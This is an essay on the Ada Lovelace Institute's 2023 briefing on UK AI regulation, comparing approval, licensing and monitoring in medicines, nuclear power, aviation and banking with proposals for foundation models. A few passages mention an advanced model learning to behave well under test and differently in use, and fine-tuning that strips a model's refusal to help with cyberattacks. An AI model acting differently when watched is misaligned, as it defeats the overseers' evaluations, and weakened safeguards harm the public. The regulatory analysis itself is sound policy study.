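# "Mission critical": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 briefing on what AI regulation can learn from other industries

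## What the briefing is and what it argues

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) is a 16-page policy briefing about how the UK should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Its subtitle is "Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety", and most of those sectors have had regulators for decades, including medicines, food, banking, aviation, railways, energy and broadcasting. The Institute published the briefing at the end of October 2023, the week the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its central claim is that if AI is going to matter to the country as much as medicine or electricity does, AI regulators will need legal powers, money and information to match.

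The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body whose stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. In July 2023, it had put 18 recommendations to ministers in *Regulating AI in the UK*. *Mission critical* is looser, offering what the Institute calls early answers and closing with a list of questions for further research. It has no numbered recommendations and does not propose that companies should need a licence to build or release an AI model.

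### The white paper and the summit

The UK government had already set out its AI policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators. It set out five principles to guide them: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them, but only if experience showed the need for it, and they ruled out a new AI regulator. They feared that early legislation would burden businesses and hamper the response to later advances. They also argued that the risk depends on how AI is used, so a chatbot that summarises a long article poses a different risk from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

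In its July paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this plan left gaps in oversight. No regulator comprehensively oversees recruitment, for example, and oversight of schools and the police is uneven. Many regulators can also act only when someone sells or uses a product, so they have little power over the companies that build foundation models. These are AI models that can do many different tasks and that other firms use to build their own products. Microsoft, for example, built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.

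The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 with around 100 participants. Its subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's scoping paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The organisers chose to focus on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system stops following human values and intentions. Both the US and China signed the resulting declaration. The summit did not produce law, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had not intended it to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that shortly before the summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

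### What "AI safety" should cover

The Institute thought the summit's subject was too narrow, and Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made its case two months beforehand in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*. They argued that "frontier" models are a poor target for rules because there is no agreed test for which models qualify and the frontier keeps moving. They also argued that a definition of safety based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every AI system then in use. The harm a system does, they added, depends heavily on where people deploy it, so an old, weak model in a benefits office can do more damage than a strong one in a laboratory. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a *Science* article the briefing cites, also called the technical agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" one, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it.

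Many others agreed. On 30 October the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, released an open letter from more than 100 organisations and individuals who called the summit "a missed opportunity" and wrote of people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan. During the summit, a dozen civil society participants, including the Institute, signed the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023). It asked for binding rules on present harms and cited the life sciences, car and aerospace industries as proof that safety regulation helps innovation. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, also called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech on 1 November, as *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports.

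The UK government defended the organisers' choice by arguing that a two-day meeting should not duplicate existing work on bias, misinformation and job losses, which were already covered by international forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by the white paper at home. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, also argued from timing when he gave evidence to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment, and nobody, including their makers, could predict what they would be able to do.

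Clifford also denied that he had excluded present harms. He told the MPs that he did regard bias as a safety risk, and described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. The official beside him, Emran Mian, called the split between long-term and present-day camps "massively oversold". Some of the disagreement was about emphasis. But Clifford conceded that it was still unsettled how far bias and unequal economic effects count as safety questions. The government's case was also weak domestically, because it left these harms to a white paper that contained no binding rules.

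The Institute's side is also open to an objection. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana calls it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put threats to civilisation and skewed image generators under one word. The Ada Lovelace Institute had partly answered this in its July paper, which argued that the remedies for both are likely to come from the same institutional capabilities. That seems right for powers to demand information or order tests. It is less convincing for expertise, because a team that can check whether a model helps to make a pathogen can't necessarily audit a benefits algorithm. In August 2025, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, the Institute was still asking who decides what "safe AI" means and still comparing AI with aviation and medicines.

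### The infrastructure argument

*Mission critical* turns the summit's own starting point into a case for regulation. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The government called the summit on the assumption that AI will transform the economy and society.
2. If it does, AI will become infrastructure, a platform on which other essential services depend. A fault in one widely used model could then spread into everything built on it.
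3. Britain governs its existing infrastructure by statute, so that systems work as intended, the public can trust them, and their benefits are widely available at a reasonable cost.
4. AI will therefore need governance as comprehensive and robust as those sectors have.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument depends on AI being transformative. The Institute does not assert that it will be, but addresses people who have already said so. A government that convenes world leaders to discuss a technology can hardly argue that the technology is too minor for a statutory regulator.

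The weakest step in the argument is the move from "transformative" to "infrastructure". Britain regulates medicines because a bad one can kill the patient, not because other industries depend on them. Danger to the user and dependence on the service are separate reasons to regulate, and the briefing conflates them. This does little harm to the conclusion, because a system that wrongly turns people down for jobs is a case for rules even if AI never becomes infrastructure, and the Institute wants action on such harms regardless. But the briefing leaves unclear which regime AI should match. Dependence suggests something like the energy regulator, while danger suggests something like the medicines regulator, which does very different work.

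It is also unclear what would become infrastructure. The Institute notes that many risks come from a particular system in a particular setting and have little to do with the capabilities of the underlying model, which favours rules for users. But only a few companies can compete in building the most advanced models, and if public services come to depend on their models, those companies will shape the safety of all of these services. This favours rules for developers. The Institute wants both kinds of rules but says little about how they would fit together.

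### The premise, three years on

The Institute considered a fundamental role for AI plausible, "if far from guaranteed". It could not tell whether the enthusiasm of 2023 marked an epochal change or the top of a hype cycle. Interest and funding had dried up before, in periods known as "AI winters", and many systems that impressed in controlled settings behaved erratically in use. Costs also looked unsustainable. The briefing cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that spending on computing for AI would overtake the GDP of the United States by 2037 if it kept growing without gains in efficiency.

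The doubt about performance looks much weaker now because models kept improving. As of late 2026, the best often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. The premise is therefore much better supported than it was in 2023, although wide use is not quite the same as being infrastructure, which depends on what stops working when a model goes down.

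The doubt about cost has held up better. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, put the cost of training a single leading model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024, and warned of an "economic winter" if returns disappoint. If costs kept growing at that rate, nearly sixfold a year, one model would cost about $7 trillion in 2030, so Martens's forecast of billions of dollars by then already assumes a sharp slowdown. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also expects growth in computing power to slow, and AI progress with it, partly because investors will not risk enormous sums on uncertain returns. A slowdown would still be a poor reason to delay regulation, because hospitals and banks that had come to rely on existing models would go on using them.

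### Four kinds of harm

The Institute argues that AI may need to be governed like other infrastructure, then asks how other sectors deal with harm. It sorts the harms of AI into four groups, which Davies and Birtwistle had already used in September, and matches each group with a similar kind of harm in another sector and a remedy used there.

| Type of harm | Examples in AI | Example from another sector | Remedy there |
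|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain: the making of a product does damage | Poor labour practices, improper use of personal data | Risks to the health of staff at nuclear sites | Legal limits on workers' exposure to radiation |
| Accidental: a product fails or acts in unintended ways | Self-driving car crashes, discrimination in sifting job applications | Medicines that do not work or that damage health | Developers must provide good enough evidence of safety and efficacy before sale |
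| Misuse: people turn a product to malicious or unintended ends | Misinformation made with chatbots or image generators | Money laundering through financial services | "Know Your Customer" rules: banks monitor and report, and face heavy fines if they fail to comply |
| Systemic: products work as intended and society still suffers | Market concentration, the combined effect of misinformation on democracy | Greenhouse gases from gas and electricity supply | Schemes for renewable electricity, renewable heat and energy efficiency from Ofgem, the energy regulator |

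The Ada Lovelace Institute explains below its table that the table is meant to show that mechanisms exist. It says the table is not exhaustive, and that the Institute is not endorsing any particular measure or judging whether any of them works.

Sunak asked how to write laws for something nobody fully understands. The table is a fair answer because it shows that regulators already do this. A medicines regulator, for example, does not know what a new drug will do, so it requires the developer to find out. Novelty alone is therefore no reason to delay regulating AI.

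The remedies may not work equally well on AI. Radiation limits protect known workers at known British sites from a dose that instruments can measure. Poor labour practices in the AI supply chain, as Davies and Birtwistle observe, mostly affect low-paid workers in the Global South, whom British inspectors cannot reach. Drug approval depends on a drug having a stated purpose, which a foundation model lacks. Checks like those banks run on account holders would miss someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, because that person has no account with anybody. Ofgem works towards a national target of net zero emissions by 2050, but damage to democratic institutions has no comparable unit of measurement.

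Loss of control, one of the two main concerns of the Bletchley Park summit, has no row of its own in the briefing's table. It would presumably fall under the accidents category, which also covers ineffective medicines. The Institute mentions extreme risks only as an example of harms from technologies that do not yet exist, and says such harms are difficult or impossible to prove.

### The regulators and their powers

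The briefing surveys eight British regulators: those for medicines, food, financial conduct, civil aviation, rail and road, gas and electricity, nuclear power and communications. The survey is thin, and for most of them the Ada Lovelace Institute only quotes a mission statement and lists some duties. It says the Civil Aviation Authority makes sure that the industry meets "the highest safety standards", but doesn't explain how the regulator does this or how aircraft are certified. On nuclear power, it mentions the regulator's legal authority and, in the table, the radiation limits, but omits the licences that nuclear sites need. People most readily associate these two industries with safety, but a reader who wants to know what AI could borrow from them has to look elsewhere.

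The Institute is more definite about regulators' powers. It observes that all of these regimes rest on statute and that none treats self-regulation, in which companies voluntarily follow agreed standards, as sufficient. It suggests that new legislation could give all regulators a common set of powers over AI. Some of these would be ex ante powers, which let a regulator set conditions, such as independent audits, before a product goes on sale or does harm. The strictest version is pre-market approval, as with medicines, where nothing may go on sale until the regulator has judged the evidence. A licence is permission to carry on an activity or run a site, which the regulator grants on conditions and can take away. Ex post powers apply after release and let a regulator investigate, impose penalties or withdraw a product. Post-market monitoring, which the briefing calls post-deployment monitoring,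 is the collection and investigation of evidence about a product in use.

The Institute also warns against fitting the rules too closely to the needs of established companies, whose expertise the government largely relied on at the time. This can end in regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

Two longer reports followed the briefing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (December 2023) examined how the US Food and Drug Administration oversees high-risk medical devices, and recommended requiring approval before foundation models go on the market. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, October 2024) drew six lessons from how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, beginning with the need for independent, adequately resourced institutions backed by statute.

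## Checks before release: approval, licences and audits

### What the briefing asks for

*Mission critical* covers checks before release in a single paragraph, which suggests measures that legislation "could" include. Ex ante powers would let regulators place conditions and penalties on AI developers. Regulators could also demand information about a company's people, policies, practices, data and models. Independent audits would examine a system's performance and likely effects before anyone deploys it.

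None of this amounts to a licence, because the list does not include a power to refuse. A company could commission the audit, get a bad result and release the system anyway, unless the regulator had made a good result one of its conditions. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as a regime in which a firm must run tests before it can go further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The paper explains that this veto gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to test in the way the regulator wants. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. These incentives are much weaker when an audit carries no veto.

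The Institute later took a firmer position. Its 2024 report by Smakman and Davies calls for regulators and independent bodies, rather than companies, to lead the development of tests. The report also argues that strong ex ante requirements are the best way to protect the public, according to *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### How medicines, nuclear power and aircraft do it

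A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain generally has to test it on people in at least three phases. Smakman and Davies describe small trials that test basic safety in healthy volunteers, then larger ones that test whether the drug works in patients. In the US, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale*, phase 1 tends to involve fewer than 100 people and lasts several months. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people and lasts up to two years, and phase 3 involves up to 3,000 and lasts one to four years. Each trial has endpoints, which are outcomes chosen in advance, such as deaths or tumour size. Researchers compare patients who get the drug with a control group, and the drug usually moves to the next phase only if it meets thresholds set in advance.

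The company then submits trial results and manufacturing data to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which decides whether they prove the drug safe and effective. The agency consults an independent commission of medical experts about complex cases. If the agency refuses approval, the company cannot sell the drug. Another body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, judges whether the drug is worth its price to the NHS. It can recommend against a drug that is safe and effective but no better than a cheaper one.

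Nuclear regulation starts earlier and covers the operator as well as the product. No company may install or operate a civil reactor in Britain without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The licence has 36 standard conditions on matters such as training, emergency plans and decommissioning. The operator must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the plant is safe. It sets out what could go wrong, how likely and how serious that would be, and why the safeguards reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator's inspectors look for weaknesses in the argument. They can stop work at set points during construction and commissioning until they are satisfied, and can order a shutdown later. The operator must justify any modification to the plant in the same way.

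An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for its design, which in Britain comes from the Civil Aviation Authority. The maker and the regulator first settle which airworthiness rules apply, and add special conditions for any feature the rules do not cover. The maker then has to show that the design complies, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests, and the regulator can withhold the certificate. Each aircraft built to the design needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Major changes to the design need fresh approval, which depends on the maker reporting them honestly. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that companies may underreport changes to avoid costs such as retraining, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

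In all these industries, the company has to produce the evidence and a public body can reject it. The biggest difference with AI is when the risk begins. A drug that fails its trials harms nobody while it sits on a shelf, but somebody could steal an AI model before it goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, or the data centres that host them, should need approval too. Nuclear licensing already requires this kind of early approval, so it is the better precedent for dealing with theft and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless based its detailed proposal on medical regulation.

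### Two gates for foundation models

*Safe before sale* draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts from industry, academia, think tanks and government. It compares foundation models with Class III medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) highest-risk category, and concludes that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Their effects could also spread much further, because millions of people use them across the economy.

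The comparison works less well for testing. To explain the FDA's process, the Institute describes hypothetical Class III software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to take blood. The developers test it at 15 sites with 50 patients each, aiming to prove 98% accuracy. Nobody could produce an equivalent accuracy figure for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions. The Institute accepts that FDA approval works because people understand where a device's risks arise and how they spread, and that people do not yet understand this for foundation models.

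"Mission critical" argues that a gate, a point where a regulator can refuse approval, works best once a risk is identifiable but before it has spread out of control. There may be no such moment for a foundation model, because some risks appear only when a hospital or a school starts using it, and by then thousands of other products may contain it. The Institute proposes one gate for models and another for high-risk applications.

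The model gate would come just before a developer makes a model widely available. The developer would submit its own tests, third-party audits and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. It might also run a sandbox, a small supervised trial in realistic conditions. The regulator would decide whether to approve the release, and in uncertain cases would take advice from a committee that included experts and representatives of the public. As there are no agreed standards for a safe model, the regulator would at first ask mainly for transparency and exploratory evidence, and set thresholds later.

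US drug regulation offers a precedent for starting this way. Carpenter and Ezell recount that when the US began regulating drugs in 1906, it could only inspect and remove medicines already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. But without a set standard for approval, a regulator has little basis for refusing it. In its early years, the Institute's scheme would probably work more like a disclosure rule than like drug approval.

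Existing sector regulators would run the application gate. For example, a company that wanted to use an approved model in a critical energy system would still need the energy regulator's permission, but the process would be easier because the model had already passed one review. The FDA has similar rules for off-the-shelf software in high-risk medical products.

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that it interviewed a small sample of people, many of whom may strongly support the FDA model. It did not try to establish whether the FDA's approach is the best one for AI, and it left open whether every foundation model should face the same checks before release. It also found that the FDA concentrates on danger to life and is weaker on wider harms. For example, some medical software misjudged the needs of Black patients because it relied on past healthcare spending, and a clinical trial may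 not reveal such a fault. This is a serious limitation for the Institute because discrimination is one of the harms it most wants regulators to prevent.

### What approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make drug approval possible. Frontier AI meets some of them only partly.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | The law defines what counts as a new drug | There is no agreed measure of which models are risky, or of when a modified model becomes a new one |
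| Identifiable firms | Developers come forward because they need patents and permission to sell | The leading developers are well known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know the common dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate their likelihood from large samples | Testers cannot list every possible harm or give each one a probability |
| Observable testing | Firms register drugs before trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Developers often test in private and document the results inconsistently |
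| Observable development | Insurers and prescribers make it hard to sell a drug in secret | Large training runs need large data centres, but smaller projects are easy to miss |
| A supportive industry and society | The number of firms is manageable, and doctors help to control use | Few firms train the largest models, but no profession controls their use |

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles to an approval system for AI are enforcement and measuring risk. Unlike a drug, an advanced model might learn in training to behave well under test and differently in use. Red teaming also tends to cover only what people have already imagined. Similarly, regulators ran stress tests on financial firms before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval may not exist yet and that lighter rules could help to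 create them.

Several conditions can fail together when a model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. Suppose a regulator approves a model and the developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A small company then fine-tunes the model and, deliberately or not, weakens its refusal to help with cyberattacks.

It is unclear whether the modified model is a new product. Most of it is unchanged, but the evidence behind the approval no longer describes how it behaves. Reports of harm from one version may not apply to the other, so the regulator can't simply pool them. The small company probably lacks the staff and inside knowledge to repeat the original tests. Nobody is likely to notice the change, because fine-tuning usually needs far less computing power than the original training. In one of Carpenter and Ezell's scenarios, the regulator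 is well informed about the original model but never sees the modified one.

For medical software, a partial remedy is to agree a plan for future changes with the FDA, after which developers need fresh approval only for a new use. The Ada Lovelace Institute adapts this idea by asking AI developers to declare the modifications they plan or foresee. A substantial change outside the plan would trigger more checks, such as an audit or red teaming. Regulators would have to be careful about passing models just because they resemble approved ones. The FDA has a fast route like this for devices, and reviews have found that successive generations of devices drifted from the use it first approved.

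Such a plan could work for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can see and limit what customers do with them, but it would do very little about downloaded copies. Regulators would therefore have to assess how a developer intends to release a model as well as the model itself. They might have to refuse publication of the weights for a model that they would allow as an online service.

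### Models or applications

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, would look first at applications. In a memo on a meeting of experts in AI and the FDA, it argues that FDA-style checks fit best where a product has a definite use, because its safety and effectiveness can then be tested. For foundation models, it sees "potentially intractable" problems, such as identifying all the possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for these models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document the models so that others can assess the applications built on them.

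AI Now also wants companies to prove that their products work. Drug companies have to do this, but AI policy has focused more on harms than on benefits. Under such a rule, a firm selling recruitment software would have to show that the software picks suitable candidates, and a useless product could fail even if nobody could prove that it did damage. The test is hard to apply to a base model, which has no stated purpose.

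*Safe before sale*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published before the memo, had already argued against leaving risks to the companies that build on a model, because the risks may have spread by then. The institute also wants an application gate, so it and AI Now disagree mainly about whether a regulator could run a model gate. AI Now has the better case on discrimination, which depends on the job, the applicants and how an employer uses the software. Its case is weaker on cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a user can ask the base model directly for help with them. A narrow model gate that tested for a few dangerous abilities would not need a list of every possible harm, but it would still need a reliable test for each ability.

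### The cost of asking permission

A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that such costs favour large companies and can lead to monopolies and high prices. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main expense is the testing, not the regulator's decision, so a quicker decision would save only part of the money. The leading AI developers could probably afford tests on this scale, given what they already spend on training, but a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model could not.

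Support may help small firms gain approval. The European Medicines Agency gives them advice and charges them lower fees, and their success rate in applications rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020. Delay is a harder problem, since a phase 3 drug trial can last four years and an AI model is often out of date within one.

The cost of approval also creates a conflict between the Ada Lovelace Institute's aims. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them all. An expensive approval process would make the AI industry easier to supervise partly by keeping competitors out, but the Institute worries that too few companies already control AI.

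Nuclear power shows how expensive projects can become when required permissions accumulate. In November 2025, the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, chaired by the economist John Fingleton, reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It partly blamed complex, risk-averse regulation and made 47 recommendations. One of its examples was the roughly £700 million cost of protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, which is under construction in Somerset.

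That bill came from environmental rules and had little to do with reactor safety, so it is a better argument against making a company satisfy several uncoordinated authorities than against safety cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two gates could create this problem if each sector regulator repeated tests the model had already passed.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on "general-purpose" models, its term for foundation models. Since August 2025, developers releasing a new model in the EU have had to document it, give information to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model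 from theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

These duties fall well short of an approval requirement. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign send the Commission a report on a model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can demand restrictions or a withdrawal, but it has no routine veto before release. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the EU has compulsory testing without the gate. *Mission critical* suggested something close to this in 2023, although the Act itself does not require an independent audit of these models. The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

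Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The rule is clear, but most fine-tuning uses far less than that, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

High-risk applications, such as recruitment software, must undergo a "conformity assessment" before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute described this in 2023 as the equivalent of an approval gate. But for most of these uses, developers assess their own systems and don't need a regulator's approval. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

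China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, officials also test the models before launch, including on political questions. In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

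## Monitoring after release, and who pays for harm

*Mission critical* only briefly covers what should happen once an AI system is in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that legislation could "in some cases" oblige companies to monitor a system's risks after release, but does not say which cases. It also suggests legal liability throughout the AI supply chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the business that uses it on the public. People who suffer harm would then have someone to claim against, and companies would have a reason to avoid causing it. Smakman and Davies later devoted two of their six lessons to monitoring and redress.

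### What tests before release miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people who take it, and its maker tests it on 3,000 people. Each person has a 99.99% chance of avoiding liver failure, so the chance that the trial finds no cases is 0.9999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 74%. The maker would need to test about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case could easily be a coincidence.

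If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will suffer liver failure. If 90% of these cases go unreported, the regulator will hear of 100, which is still far more evidence than the trial provided. The patients will also be more varied than those in the trial. *Nonmedical prescriber experiences of training and competence to report adverse drug reactions* explains that the pattern of side effects may change once elderly people, or people with other illnesses and prescriptions, start taking a drug.

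The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If it gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Developers can run a million simulated conversations far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit a million patients. But simulated users may not behave like real ones, and somebody has to recognise the bad answers.

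### Reports from doctors, pilots and banks

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in the 1960s, after thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for nausea, caused birth defects. Health workers, patients and carers can report a suspected side effect without having to prove that the drug caused it. Drug companies are legally required to report, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*. For established medicines, the regulator asks for reports of only serious or unexpected reactions. New medicines carry a black triangle on the packaging, usually for five years, and the regulator asks for reports of every suspected reaction to them.

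The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency then looks for reactions that are reported disproportionately often for one drug. If 5% of the reports about a drug mention liver failure, against 0.5% for all other drugs, the agency has good reason to investigate. This comparison can still work when many reactions go unreported. If people report a tenth of all reactions to every drug, both percentages stay the same. Uneven reporting distorts the comparison more, for example when a newspaper story prompts a rush of reports about one medicine. After investigating, the agency can change the warnings, restrict the drug's uses or withdraw its authorisation.

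In aviation, the people most likely to notice a problem must report it. British pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report events that endangered an aircraft or could have, normally within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Their employer has another 72 hours to tell the Civil Aviation Authority, and must then analyse the event and act on any safety risk it finds. The law stops employers from punishing people who report honest mistakes, but does not protect those guilty of gross negligence.

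A separate body, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, investigates accidents and serious incidents. It does not assign blame, and its independence from the Civil Aviation Authority leaves it free to criticise the regulator. Recipients of its safety recommendations have 90 days to reply but do not have to accept them.

Banks look for suspicious payments without waiting for a complaint. Their software compares each customer's transactions with what the bank knows about that customer, and flags oddities such as a student's account that receives £50,000 and sends it abroad the same day. If staff check the payment and are still suspicious, the bank must report it to the National Crime Agency. The bank may have to hold the money while the agency decides whether to object, and staff must not tip off the customer.

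Failing to report a suspicion can be a crime, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million in 2021 for weaknesses in its transaction monitoring. Banks therefore have good reason to report anything doubtful. The agency receives more than 800,000 reports a year, which makes the important ones hard to find.

### How well monitoring works

Smakman and Davies report that 47% of follow-up requirements for European cancer drugs were not completed on time. The original study, *Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014* (Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues, 2022), found that 30% were late. It examined 200 requirements that the agency had attached to 45 drugs. The 47% comes from the 75 requirements that called for new clinical studies. Companies completed 40 of these (53%) on time, 25 (a third) were late, and ten were still running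 and had not missed a deadline.

The agency's response is more worrying than the delays. It can suspend or revoke a drug's authorisation when a company fails to do the required work, but Cherla and colleagues found that it had permanently authorised 24 of the 30 drugs with late or unfinished requirements.

The American figures vary widely. Moore and Furberg's *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (2014) found that, for drugs the US approved in 2008, companies had met 26 of 85 follow-up commitments five years later. Al-Faruque's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (2026) reports on a newer study of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, which found that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials, or 86%. For required studies in children, however, RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, gives a completion rate of 28% after a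 median of 5.6 years.

These papers counted different kinds of work, and an unfinished study is not necessarily late. More than half of the studies in children were still under way, and the FDA had expected many to take over five years. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence of neglect than they seem, although patients still take the drugs during those years while the risks remain uncertain.

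The other headline figure in Smakman and Davies, taken from a 2019 review, is that about 90% of adverse drug reactions in the UK go unreported. An earlier review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The median was 85% in studies of particular serious reactions.

The 90% is best read as a rough average. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Cards with English hospital records for 20 types of reaction. Reports ranged from zero to 130% of the number of hospital cases, depending on the type of reaction. Under-reporting appeared to be less common when the patient died.

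### Would it work for AI?

Despite this record, Smakman and Davies conclude that AI needs monitoring because new data can change a system's behaviour and good results in one setting may not carry over to another. They think better resources would make monitoring more effective.

The point about settings is strong. An employer may have to check whom a recruitment tool rejected to discover that it suits some jobs badly. The point about new data needs some adjustment, since many models do not learn from their users after release. They change because developers update them or because other people build things around them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can become more capable when it has more computing time for each answer, or when someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory.

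Chatbots change more often than drugs, whose active ingredients stay the same for decades. A report about a chatbot is therefore much less useful unless it records which version gave the answer and what instructions and tools it had. The FDA uses unique identifiers for medical devices partly to help investigators find the cause of an incident. "Mission critical" relates this idea to a register of AI chips, but an identifier for each version of a model would be more useful for tracing harm.

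More money would solve only part of the problem. The European Medicines Agency set deadlines for cancer drugs and had the power to punish delay, but it let most of the drugs through anyway. An AI regulator would need to decide the consequence of delay in advance, for example by granting permission that expires unless the company produces the evidence. US drug law has moved in this direction. According to ConsultantLive, the FDA now has more authority to ensure confirmatory trials are under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report progress every six months.

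AI companies that run models on their own servers have one advantage over drug companies, which is that they can search conversations for signs of misuse, much as banks search transactions. Ansari finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of 20 techniques for monitoring, checking or restricting models in use. But searching conversations intrudes on users' privacy, and a developer can see what its model wrote but not what happened next. For example, it cannot tell that an employer rejected a good candidate because of a bad summary. It also cannot see how people use downloaded copies of the model.

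Many people harmed by AI would also not know they had anything to report. A doctor can recognise liver failure, but a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used software, let alone that it was biased. Bias shows up in patterns across thousands of applications, so employers would have to look for it themselves or let an auditor do so.

Reports of individual incidents are even less useful for systemic harm. The Bank of England runs annual stress tests to see whether large banks could survive a severe but plausible shock, and Smakman and Davies suggest developing a similar test for AI. It might show what hospitals and banks would do if a model they all relied on failed for a week.

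### Who pays

Experts interviewed by Smakman and Davies said that people injured by a medicine have little chance of winning in a British court. Every drug harms some patients, so a side effect does not prove that the drug was defective or that anyone was at fault. With AI, it may also be unclear whom to sue. If a lender's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, the cause could be the original model, another firm's fine-tuning or the lender's failure to test the chatbot, none of which the customer can inspect.

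New EU product liability rules partly address this problem for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects even without negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone rejected for a job because of biased software cannot use them to claim compensation. In Britain, it is still unclear whether software on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

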